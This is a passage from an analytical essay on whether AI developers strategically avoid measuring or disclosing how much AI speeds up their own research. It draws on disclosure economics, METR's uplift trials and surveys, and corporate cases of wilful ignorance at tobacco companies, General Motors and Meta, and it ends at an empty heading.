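Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020), in *How often do managers withhold information?*, fitted a model of this kind to managers' annual earnings forecasts. They estimate that non-strategic obstacles, such as a lack of information, prevent disclosure 35% of the time, and that informed managers withhold what they know 17% of the time. So of every 100 possible forecasts, 35 are missing because the manager had no information or could not disclose it, and 11 because the manager chose to stay silent. About a quarter of silent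 managers are therefore withholding information.

Informed managers seem to withhold less often than the simplest theory suggests. In the one-period Dye model, with p = 0.65 and normally distributed values, they would withhold 34% of the time, twice the estimated rate.

In *The dynamics of concealment*, Bertomeu, Marinovic and colleagues (2022) fitted a different model, in which managers build reputations over time, to the earnings forecasts of US public companies. They estimate that managers have better information than investors roughly half the time, and that firms conceal information roughly 40% of the time, more than double the earlier figure. Concealment increases investors' uncertainty by just under 8%, compared with 3% in the 2020 study.

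The gap between these studies suggests how much the answer depends on the model. An earlier version of the 2020 work by Ma, Bertomeu and Marinovic used quarterly forecasts and estimated strategic withholding at between 4.3% and 20.7%. It also rejected the hypothesis of strategic reporting for between a third and two thirds of firms, whereas *The dynamics of concealment* finds that 80% of firms manage information strategically. I would not put much weight on any single percentage. In all the estimates, though, managers often lack information they can disclose, and some informed managers stay silent on purpose.

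Models of this kind assume that investors read silence correctly, so these estimates are not evidence that they do. If investors are lenient, the method will count some developers who are hiding a figure as having none. The error may be small. With half of developers silent and λ = 0.25, the method would estimate that 75% of developers have a figure when the true share is 79%.

The method also needs a lot of data. In simulations that Bertomeu, Liang and Marinovic ran for the disclosure-cost model, the estimates had little bias with samples of 200 or more. Few companies develop frontier AI, and nobody has 200 comparable observations of whether they published a research speedup.

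### People who choose not to know

In all these studies, senders either have information or don't. Psychologists and economists have separately tested whether people avoid free information.

In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) asked students to choose between two payments for themselves and an anonymous partner. When students knew all the payoffs, they could take $6 and leave their partner $1, or take $5 each. About three quarters chose the even split. Other students knew only their own payoffs, $6 from one option and $5 from the other. The $6 option might leave their partner with $1 or with $5, and they could click a button to find out for free. About 44% did not click. When the $6 option did leave the partner with only $1, fewer than 40% of students chose the $5 option instead.

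The sample was small, but later experiments had similar results. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) combined results from 6,531 participants in games of this type. About 40% avoided learning the consequences of their choices, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when participants were told the consequences. Some may have avoided the information out of laziness, but many seem to have wanted an excuse to be less generous.

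Information in these games was free, and in a model of secret measurement where knowledge triggers no duty, free information can't hurt. It could hurt in these games probably because knowledge creates a duty of conscience. A student who knows that a partner will get only $1 has to give up a dollar or feel selfish.

An AI developer might avoid measuring its speedup for a similar reason, but the experiments are weak evidence that it would. The students decided alone, within minutes and with only a few dollars at stake. Companies could avoid information less than individuals do, because one curious engineer with access to the logs may be enough to work out the speedup, and because a company can use the figure to run its business, while the students had no use for the information except to be kind. Companies could also avoid information more, because they can divide responsibility so that no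 employee feels obliged to ask, and their lawyers may advise against asking.

### Reading an AI developer's silence

A sophisticated reader should not always assume the worst, because what a developer hides depends on how all of its readers react, including the lenient ones. If everyone knows that the developer has a figure and most readers have λ = 0.25, the developer will hide speedups below 1.4, and the best estimate of a silent developer's speedup is 1.2 rather than the worst case of 1. In the Jin experiment, a receiver who always guessed 1 after silence would also have guessed too low on average.

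Readers should probably still be more suspicious than comes naturally, since people err towards kindness even in games much simpler than a developer's report.

Experience may not correct these errors. Investors who misjudge a company's silence about its earnings find out when it reports them, but an outsider may never learn a developer's true research speedup. METR's assessment of Anthropic gave readers a rare chance to compare a developer's public statement with outside evidence, but it covered only one company at one point in time.

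None of these experiments lets a sender decide in secret whether to measure and then decide whether to disclose the result, which is the situation that matters most for strategic non-measurement. Most of the receivers were students guessing a number or bidding for an asset, whereas a regulator must either restrict a developer or leave it alone. Experienced analysts might also do better than students. The experimenters decided what counted as being informed, which is far less clear for research speedups.

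## How AI research speedups are measured, and how hard it is

A developer that says it does not know how much AI speeds up its research could well be telling the truth. Nobody observes how the same laboratory would perform without AI, and its past is a poor substitute because the developer has since hired people, bought computing power and used up some of the easier ideas.

The harder it is to fill in this missing comparison, the more believable "we do not know" is, and the lower p is, the chance outsiders give to the developer having a figure it could back up. If a usable estimate took years of experiments, p would be low and outsiders could infer little from silence. If it took a few days with records the company already keeps, p would be close to 1.

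### One tool, many speedups

Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half on tasks such as planning experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and doesn't change the rest, the same work takes 0.5/10 + 0.5 = 0.55 of a week, so the researcher is about 1.8 times faster overall. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would be only twice as fast.

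The researcher will probably change their mix of work, though, and write more code because coding now takes less time. If they still spend half the week coding, they produce ten times as much code as before and the same amount of everything else. That would have taken 5.5 weeks without AI, so AI makes them 5.5 times faster on the new mix of tasks. But their output is less than 5.5 times as valuable, because they would not have bothered to write most of that code without AI. If the value of research is the square root of the amount of code times the amount of other work, a common kind of assumption in economics, it rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. METR draws the same distinction between old tasks, new tasks and value in *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026).

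All these figures describe individual uplift. The research speedup is lower than the gain in value, because AI does not give the researcher more computing power for experiments. If labour and computing power count equally, as in Cotra's reconciliation, 3.2 times the labour gives √3.2 ≈ 1.8 times the research. Overall progress speeds up even less if some of it comes from larger training runs, because faster research does not make those runs larger. If larger runs account for a third of progress, overall progress is 2/3 × 1.8 + 1/3 ≈ 1.5 times as fast.

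| Quantity | Figure in the example |
|---|---|
| Speed of coding | 10 |
| Speed on the new mix of tasks | 5.5 |
| Value of the researcher's output | 3.2 |
| Speed on the old mix of tasks | 1.8 |
| Research speedup | 1.8 |
| Pace of overall progress | 1.5 |

A developer could honestly publish any of these figures as the effect of AI on its work. It would presumably choose one from the top of the table to impress investors and one from the bottom to reassure a regulator.

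### Taking AI away at random

The cleanest way to supply the missing comparison is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who works with AI or which tasks they use it for. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran such a trial for METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). They asked 16 experienced programmers to list real tasks in projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. Because the programmers defined the tasks in advance, AI could not make them look more productive by writing longer code or splitting one task into several.

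Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The slowdown result is out of date, since most participants used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet and AI has improved greatly since. The gap between the believed and measured effects is still relevant, because staff surveys collect this kind of belief.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. By then many people did not want to work without AI. In February, METR (2026) judged the data unreliable, mainly for this reason. Some programmers refused to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

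In the raw results, AI cut task times by 18% for programmers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. Both are probably too low, because the missing tasks were the ones where AI helps most. METR also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once could not easily say how long any one task had taken, since they worked on something else while they waited.

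These problems get worse as AI gets better. If AI doubles the speed of a team of 20 researchers, the developer loses half a month of the whole team's work by withholding AI for a month. A company could therefore give a good reason for refusing to run this experiment. Keeping the groups apart would also be hard, because researchers without AI would still use code and results from colleagues who had it.

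One way around the refusals is to compare two AI models instead of comparing work with and without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned each participant either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its later model Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

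A developer could repeat this with each new model and multiply the results. Three steps of 1.8 would make people 5.8 times as fast as with the oldest model. But the errors multiply too, so if the true gain at each step were 1.5, the total would be only 3.4. The chain also starts from an older model rather than from no AI, and each link covers one well-defined, day-long task. Chan and colleagues rate trials of this general kind as moderately feasible, and warn that the results depend heavily on which people and tasks the experimenter picks.

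No trial of this sort measures the research speedup itself. A laboratory's research takes months, and its teams compete for the same computing power. If every team wrote code twice as fast, they might all just wait longer for their experiments to run.

### Asking the staff

Surveys need no control group, because respondents imagine the comparison themselves. In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. One question asked about speed, and three asked about value in different ways. One value question asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

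The median answer on speed was 3, while the median answers on value ranged from 1.4 to 2. The coding example predicts a gap in this direction, since people who use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped gain more in speed than in value. The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 a year earlier and expected it to be 2.5 a year later.

There are several reasons to doubt the size of these answers. Two of the value questions should have had matching answers but did not. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew that people had overestimated AI's effect in the 2025 trial by about 40 percentage points. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied,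 so the sample may not be typical.

Subtracting 40 points from every answer would be the wrong way to correct for this. People had little practice with AI agents in early 2025, and Chan and colleagues point out that staff who grow used to AI may come to underestimate it. A company can still detect changes by asking the same people the same survey question every few months.

Surveys are cheap, which is a big advantage when the question is what developers could know. They would still be cheap if AI companies followed METR's advice to ask about value instead of speed, and to survey managers or staff who study productivity, not only the people using the tools.

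### Counting output and reading logs

An AI company's computers already record a lot about its work, including every piece of code that staff add to a project. Counting this output avoids relying on people's memories, but the output may be worth less than it used to be. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individuals produced more, but the time spent reviewing their code, bugs per developer and failures per change all grew several times faster than output.

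The research organisation Epoch AI tried to measure the work behind code changes instead of counting lines. It studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. Contributors finished more than an estimated 24 hours' worth of such work on 2% of their working days in the second quarter of 2025, and on 8% a year later.

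The first figure represents only two days out of 101, so the growth rate means little. But the share was about 1% in the second half of 2025, and the later figures rest on more than 800 days each, so the rise in 2026 looks real. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. The three models ranked the changes similarly by difficulty, but their time estimates differed. For a typical change, the highest was 2.5 times the lowest.

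Logs of conversations with AI tools can provide some of the information missing from the finished code. METR's *Notes* describe how Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with the coding tool Claude Code to put an upper bound on their productivity gains. According to Epoch AI, estimates made with this method were within a factor of 2 to 3 of human estimates. Random errors of that size would largely cancel out over thousands of tasks, but a general tendency to overestimate would not.

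Neither method records how people spend the rest of their time. Chan and colleagues suggest using AI software to sort what is on a researcher's screen into activities such as coding, running experiments and checking AI's work. They consider this only moderately feasible, mostly because of privacy concerns. The software would miss ideas that come to someone on a walk, but it would show whether the hours saved on coding went into research or into reviewing more code.

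### Following the models

Outsiders can track how fast a developer's models improve without observing its staff. If the models start to improve faster when the developer adopts AI, AI may be the reason. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original analysis showed that the length of task leading models could complete doubled every four months. But there is no simple rule for converting longer tasks into faster research, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

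Newsroom America reports that models improve most where a computer can check the answer. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Choosing what to study takes the same kind of judgement as designing tests, so a trend in coding and mathematics scores could overstate how much AI helps with research as a whole.

The result depends heavily on how one draws the trend. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. That covers nearly the whole range of 1 to 3 that outsiders in the running example started with. Internal evidence narrows the range but does not settle the matter. METR had access to such evidence and found that much of what Anthropic later redacted could support more than one interpretation.

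Measuring a trend also doesn't show what caused it. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how much less computing power a developer needs each year to reach a given score, but they point out that better data or larger training runs could produce the same improvement as AI assistance.

### From uplift to research speedup

Even with a perfect measure of individual uplift, converting it into a research speedup would remain a problem. Researchers disagreed about this conversion in 2026, after Anthropic reported that its staff estimated their productivity gain at about 4x.

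In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt points out that this answer could mean several things:

- AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking.
- AI is as useful as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less because people have to coordinate and some work cannot be split up.
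- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which is weaker still because some of it was worth doing only because AI made it easy.

Greenblatt thought the first reading very unlikely and guessed that the right number for it was about 1.55. To convert an employee speedup into a research speedup, he raises it to the power 0.55, holding computing power for experiments fixed. If employees were four times as fast, research would go about 2.15 times as fast (4^0.55). He attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, so overall progress would go about 1.75 times as fast.

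The power of 0.55 is a guess. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the research speedup between 1.5x and 2.6x for the same staff. A developer could therefore know its individual uplift exactly and still be unsure whether its research was going twice as fast.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from the amount of code produced rather than from opinions. Anthropic had said that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of researchers' time and that AI does not help with the other half. Under the square-root rule from the coding example, eight times as much code has √8 ≈ 2.8 times the value.

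Kwa argues that the extra code has some value even if code is only useful together with other work, because researchers who spend their time sensibly would not otherwise have written it. If every piece of research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only let a researcher do twice as much of both, so writing eight times as much code would be pointless. Across a wide range of assumptions about how well code can replace other work, the uplift stays between about 2.75 and 2.9. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7.

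The argument assumes that people use their time well and that a line of code does as much as it used to. METR's 2025 trial suggests that AI code might be about 1.8 times as long for the same function, although that estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for the extra length lowers Kwa's figure to about 2. Researchers may also write code because it has become fun, or build things they hardly need. If AI code were 1.5 times as long and half of it were worthless, the eightfold rise in code would be only a 2.7-fold rise in useful code, and the uplift would fall to 1.6. Kwa thinks corrections this large are unlikely and settles on about 2.5, but says that others at METR disagree.

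These estimates of individual uplift, 1.55 and 2.5, are far apart, but Greenblatt's formula turns them into much closer research speedups of about 1.3 and 1.7. The estimates come from slightly different months and might share the same mistakes. Still, two outsiders with very little public information both put Anthropic's research speedup in the first half of 2026 below 2. Anthropic had the survey responses, the code and the people who wrote it, so it could presumably have made a better estimate.

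People who compare such estimates also need to check whether they refer to doubling research speed or overall progress. Under Greenblatt's formula, researchers must become 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of research but 5.3 times as fast to double overall progress, because faster research doesn't increase the size of training runs. A developer can therefore truthfully deny having doubled its overall progress well after its research speed has doubled.

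### What a developer could cheaply record

None of these methods gives an exact speedup, so a developer can credibly say it does not know the exact figure. But it still has plenty of evidence for an estimate. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated research and with what effects, and they judge how hard each would be to collect and how sensitive it would be to share. The table lists the measures most relevant to speedups.

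| Record | Ease of collection | Sensitivity | Why it is not a speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models' scores on AI research tasks | High | Low | Real research is less tidy than a test |
| Staff surveys | High | Low | The answers are subjective |
| Computing's share of research spending | High | Moderate | Larger training runs also raise it |
| How the company divides its computing power | Moderate to high | High | Demand for its products also changes it |
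| Number and seniority of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Funding and the job market also change it |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Hours do not show the quality of the work |
| Trials of people with and without AI | Moderate | Low to moderate | Results depend on the people and the tasks |

Most of the easy records already exist in some form. Companies track spending for their accounts and tax returns, staff numbers for their payroll, and computing power because it is expensive. None of these records is enough to measure a speedup alone, and even together they could mislead. Chan and colleagues note that AI could take over nearly all research tasks while progress was still limited by one that only people can do, such as setting the overall direction. But a developer could hardly believe that its speedup was close to 1 if its staff reported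 large gains, its researchers spent little time coding, and it was shifting computing power to its own AI agents.

Some records are easy to collect but could help competitors if published. Rivals could learn a lot from how a developer divides its computing power, so the developer can easily justify withholding that information on competitive grounds. They would learn much less from a summary of a staff survey. If a developer withholds both, outsiders should infer more from the missing survey.

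Developers need only rough knowledge of their speedups for unraveling to start. Suppose every developer can work out, and let an auditor confirm, whether its speedup is in the bottom, middle or top third of the range from 1 to 3, but nothing more precise. If everyone knows this, developers in the top third will disclose to impress investors, and then those in the middle third will too. Investors will estimate a silent developer's speedup at 1.33, the average of the bottom third. If they instead thought that only an exact figure counted, and that half of developers had one, they would estimate 1.83. A regulator's corresponding estimates would be 2.67 and 2.17.

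It therefore makes sense to estimate p separately for precise and rough measurements. The probability that a leading developer has a precise, defensible estimate of its speedup is probably low, but the probability that it could produce a rough one from its own records is high, perhaps above 0.9. A developer that says only "we can't measure this precisely" hasn't said whether it could produce a rough estimate. It would still need to be able to back up that estimate. Chan and colleagues warn that companies would collect most of these data themselves and might understate automation for fear of government intervention, so an outsider would need to check at least some of the records.

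A company can produce a loose estimate honestly or because the looseness suits it. It might send its staff a one-line poll about productivity because it is in a hurry, or because the result would be easy to quote if flattering and easy to dismiss if not. The data would look the same either way. Similarly, estimates of the trend in Anthropic's models range from 1.1 to 2.9, and an analyst could choose a method that gives a result near either end in good faith or because they wanted that result. The company's later conduct is better evidence of its motive, such as whether it reworded a question that critics had called ambiguous and whether it kept the same method after a result it did not like.

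## How organisations avoid producing or receiving knowledge

So far we have treated a firm as one person who either has a figure or doesn't. In a real company, an analyst may have the figure while the executive who decides what to publish has never heard of it. For the purposes of Dye's model, the firm has the figure only if that executive does.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that somebody at a developer has estimated its research speedup. The estimate has to pass through two managers, each of whom forwards it 70% of the time, whether it is high or low. The executive then has only a 44% chance of receiving it (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7). If outsiders know this, a developer that wants to look fast can hide speedups below 1.86, compared with 1.48 if the analyst reported straight to the executive. The argument that somebody there must know is therefore weaker than it sounds. But an executive can always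 ask for the figure, so this will last only if nobody at the top is keen to know it.

Employees' interests can also differ from the developer's. With p = 0.5, measuring in secret is worth 0.34 to the developer in units of speedup, but a team leader might get credit for a figure worth publishing (a 59% chance) and blame for any other (41%). If the blame hurts more than about 1.4 times as much as the credit helps, the leader won't measure, even though the developer would benefit from knowing the result.

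Plausible deniability is a person's ability to deny knowing something without anyone being able to prove that they knew. An executive may have it because subordinates withheld the fact, or because they reported it only in a conversation that left no record. The second case is much more convenient for the firm because the executive can still act on the information.

### Six ways not to know

The simplest way to avoid producing knowledge is never to commission a study. Budgets don't list unfunded studies, so this leaves a record only if somebody proposed the study and a manager turned it down.

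Stopping a study early is riskier, since somebody has usually seen the first results. The firm ends up with a weak finding, which it can call unreliable, rather than a solid one. It can also let a study run when the early results are good.

A firm can share results only orally, or send them through its lawyers. Legal privilege lets a client withhold from a court its confidential requests for legal advice and the answers it receives. It does not cover the underlying facts, so copying in a lawyer doesn't make a survey result privileged. But outsiders may have to fight for years to see a document the firm has marked as privileged.

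An organisation can avoid knowledge by splitting facts among units, because each part may look harmless alone. For example, one team might know how much faster staff write code, and another how long experiments wait for computing power. Unless someone has access to both, nobody can estimate the research speedup.

Managers can also soften bad news as they pass it up. Suppose an analyst estimates a speedup of 2.6, when everyone expected 2, and each manager who passes the estimate on moves it a quarter of the way back towards 2. After four managers, the estimate is 2.19, just under the regulator's limit of 2.2 in our earlier example, though no manager changed it by more than 0.15. An executive who knew about this habit could work backwards to 2.6, so the filtering hides the original estimate only if the executive doesn't do that.

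Finally, a firm can choose a metric that cannot be used to answer the question. It might count complaints instead of users harmed, or measure individual uplift instead of the research speedup. This is probably the most comfortable way to avoid learning the answer, because the firm can still show that it measures a great deal.

| Mechanism | Who usually acts | Record that remains | What could expose it |
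|---|---|---|---|
| No study | Whoever controls the budget | At most a rejected proposal | The person who proposed it, or a study by outsiders |
| Study stopped early | A senior manager or a lawyer | The plan, contracts and first results | Research staff, contractors, or a lawsuit |
| Results kept oral or privileged | Lawyers and the staff they advise | Nothing, or a document outsiders can't see | Testimony under oath, or a judge who rejects the privilege |
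| Facts split among units | Whoever sets up teams and access rights | Each unit's part | An investigator who can read all the files |
| News filtered on its way up | Every manager in the chain | Successive drafts | A comparison of the first draft with the last |
| Metric that cannot answer | Whoever designs the measurement | Plenty of data about something else | An expert who asks what the metric could have shown |

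People who are supposed to avoid a subject need to know what it is. In *Agnotology in Action*, a conversation between the historians Peter Galison and Robert Proctor, Galison describes a manual that listed what censors had to keep from the public, including disasters, toxicities and production shortfalls. A company that wants its staff to avoid certain questions also has to let them know which ones, even if only through a lawyer's remark in a meeting. Neglect needs no instructions, so deliberate ignorance should leave more traces than neglect, at least when it involves many people.

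### Whether anyone has to intend it

Sociologists disagree about how much of this avoidance is deliberate. Diane Vaughan developed the best-known account of how it happens unintentionally by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the rocket boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F because cold threatened the rubber seals. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

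Vaughan looked at the years before that argument, during which engineers and managers had come to regard odd behaviour by the seals as normal. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* explains that what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, a lack of communication within the layers of NASA's administration, made this worse. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a short summary of Vaughan's book, adds that knowledge was scattered among silos that tended to be secretive. An organisation that is large and divided enough will produce ignorance even if nobody wants it.

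In 2012, the management scholars Mats Alvesson and André Spicer proposed the idea of functional stupidity, in which capable people stop questioning assumptions and asking for reasons because this makes work go more smoothly and helps their careers. Managers may encourage this in general without having any particular fact in mind. *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations* (Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer, 2022) examines ignorance that people choose.

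*Concerted ignorance* (Katz, 1979) describes habits that let colleagues help each other avoid finding things out, such as dismissing criticism as enemy propaganda, or presenting a firing as a resignation so that nobody asks what happened. Each person knows what not to ask, so the small acts are intentional, but nobody needs to have planned the overall result.

Linsey McGoey treats ignorance as a resource. In *The logic of strategic ignorance* (2012), McGoey examines how the US Food and Drug Administration licensed Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure, and argues that ignorance helps people deny liability after a crisis. On this account, someone must use the ignorance but need not have created it. Some of McGoey's examples do involve deliberate action. In *Ignorance should be no defence when things go wrong* (University of Essex, 2019), McGoey says that Tony Blair, as British prime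 minister, pressed the attorney general to halt a bribery investigation into the arms company BAE Systems.

Proctor uses the word agnotology for the study of how ignorance arises. The term also covers innocent ignorance, but Proctor's main example is the tobacco industry's deliberate campaign to make the public doubt that smoking was harmful. The ignorance in that example was among smokers, though, not inside the companies.

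Strategic non-measurement requires a motive, so structural secrecy and functional stupidity are not forms of it, even though outsiders would hear the same "we don't know". Concerted ignorance and strategic ignorance qualify as strategic non-measurement only if the people involved wanted to avoid having the result.

### Tobacco: a pact not to look

In 2006 US federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the major tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades about the effects of smoking. The evidence included a "gentleman's agreement" among the companies not to do animal research on smoking and disease in their own laboratories. R. J. Reynolds closed its animal laboratory in 1970. The companies denied fraud, but an appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009.

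A pact like this makes sense in the model of secret measurement, because firms as a group are better off if nobody measures. It should also be unstable, because each firm gains by measuring alone, and this pact was. In 1971 Philip Morris bought a laboratory in Cologne, Germany, where it could do work it considered too risky to do in the United States. Thomas Osdene, a senior scientist at the company, wrote in handwritten notes about shipping documents to Cologne and destroying any important letters that arrived at his home.

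The case is partly one of ignorance, because the companies limited what they studied in America, and partly one of deniability, because Philip Morris was willing to pay for the answers as long as the record stayed abroad. Proctor's account fits the public campaign well, but McGoey's is more useful for understanding the closed laboratories.

### General Motors: a fact that nobody put together

In the early 2000s, General Motors began selling cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn off the engine, and with it the power steering and airbags. GM did not recall the cars until February 2014. A fund that GM set up later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

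GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken so long. Valukas's report to the board in 2014 describes several of the mechanisms in the table:

- Engineers knew that the cars stalled but classed this as a matter of customer convenience. They therefore judged repairs by cost and did not treat them as urgent.
- People working on the stalling did not realise that turning the switch also disabled the airbags, although GM had designed the cars that way.
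- A Wisconsin state trooper made the connection in a 2007 crash report. GM had a copy in its files, but its investigators did not act on it.
- An engineer approved a better switch in 2006 without changing the part number, so later investigators could not see why newer cars had fewer problems. An expert working for a victim's family found the change in 2013 by comparing switches.
- Some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed that GM's lawyers did not want any.

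GM staff called it the "GM nod" when everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show that someone else was responsible.

Valukas described a long failure to understand the problem, not a plot to hide it. The chief executive, Mary Barra, accepted the findings and dismissed 15 employees. GM commissioned the report, so it may have gone easy on senior executives. In 2015, in an agreement that let it avoid trial, GM admitted that from about the spring of 2012 it had failed to tell its regulator about the defect, and it paid $900 million. So there were probably years of real ignorance followed by nearly two years of concealment.

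Vaughan's account explains the first period best, because the facts were all inside the company and nobody combined them. The meetings without notes are closer to Katz's account. Somebody intended the lack of notes if the employees were right about what the lawyers wanted, but otherwise people stopped writing things down because of a rumour.

### Meta: research stopped or restricted

The evidence about Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is newer and more disputed. Meta also develops AI, but the allegations concern its social media and virtual reality products.

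In a 2020 project called Mercury, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook. According to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. School districts suing Meta allege that it then called off further work, blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about the company, and told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

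Meta's reason has some merit. The participants knew that they had given up Facebook, and those who had read that it was bad for them may have expected to feel better. But the usual remedy for a flawed study of an important question is a better study. One of Meta's researchers also insisted that the effect on social comparison was real. Blaming the press looks rather like Katz's "enemy propaganda", although Meta's explanation could be correct even if it was convenient.

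#### What the researchers say

Two former Meta researchers testified to the US Senate in September 2025. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025) reports a survey in which 44% of virtual reality users had experienced some harm in the previous three weeks, most often rudeness. Sattizahn alleges that Meta then removed questions about psychological harm from the research because the answers were too "risky" to have. He also alleges that Meta had outside contractors hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know of them.

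In *Statement of Cayce Savage*, Savage (2025) says Meta told her not to investigate which harms children experienced in virtual reality, so she can't say how common they are. She alleges that Meta avoided collecting data on users' ages and then said it had no record of large numbers of underage users. Her explanation is that if Meta had acknowledged these children, a federal privacy law would have required it to remove them.

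AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports six researchers' claim that lawyers screened and sometimes vetoed sensitive work to "establish plausible deniability". A letter from Senator Blackburn's office cites guidance that researchers could not ask teenagers questions "which might lead them to discuss things like dieting or body image concerns". A survey that follows this rule can't measure how many teenagers have such concerns, however many people answer. ABC News' *Ex-Meta engineer says Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach on kids* (2026) reports that at a trial in August 2026, the former engineering director Arturo Béjar described Instagram's attitude to children under 13 as "Don't ask, don't tell".

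Meta disputes this picture. Its spokesperson Dani Lever told *The Washington Post* that the researchers had stitched together a few examples, and that since the start of 2022 the company had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division, including some on young people's safety. Lever also said that privacy rules require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025) calls Meta's replies to the newspaper "dishonest, at best".

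The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists several ways Meta did look for children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram. For example, the company suspended Facebook users who tried to change their date of birth to one that would make them under 13.

Sattizahn and Savage both say that Meta tightened its control of research after Frances Haugen, another former employee, disclosed internal findings in 2021. Kenny (2023), in *Constructing unknowers, destroying whistleblowers*, regards whistleblowing as a way to counter organisational ignorance, and warns that reprisals frighten others into silence. If Sattizahn and Savage are right, a leak can also make a firm expect more leaks and become less willing to start research that might leak.

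#### What the lawyers advised

The best evidence comes from four internal Meta documents written between November 2022 and July 2023, because a judge has read them. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia wrote in her October 2025 *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* that Meta's lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research. One document describes efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the litigation risk. Two others relay advice to remove findings that government investigators could use.

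Williams ordered Meta to hand over the documents under an exception to privilege for advice that furthers a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. The exception required only probable cause, and Williams stated that whether Meta had actually committed such misconduct was not before the court. Engadget reported in *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* that Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed". That may be true, but it doesn't answer the charge of blocking research, because a study that is blocked before it starts produces no findings to delete.

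Meta's side has a respectable argument. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* warns that the ruling could extend the exception to routine legal advice. Lawyers have good reasons to tell staff not to write down more than their data support, and a company that feared exposure might consult its lawyers less. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) reports that the appeals court nevertheless refused in July 2026 to intervene. It would have intervened only if the record had clearly ruled out that Meta used its lawyers' advice to further a fraud.

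Plaintiffs in the federal litigation have also challenged Meta's privilege claims. Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that their lawyers complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and pointed to Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", short for attorney-client privilege. The judge ordered Meta to review its privilege claims for 300 documents.

#### Where the cases stand

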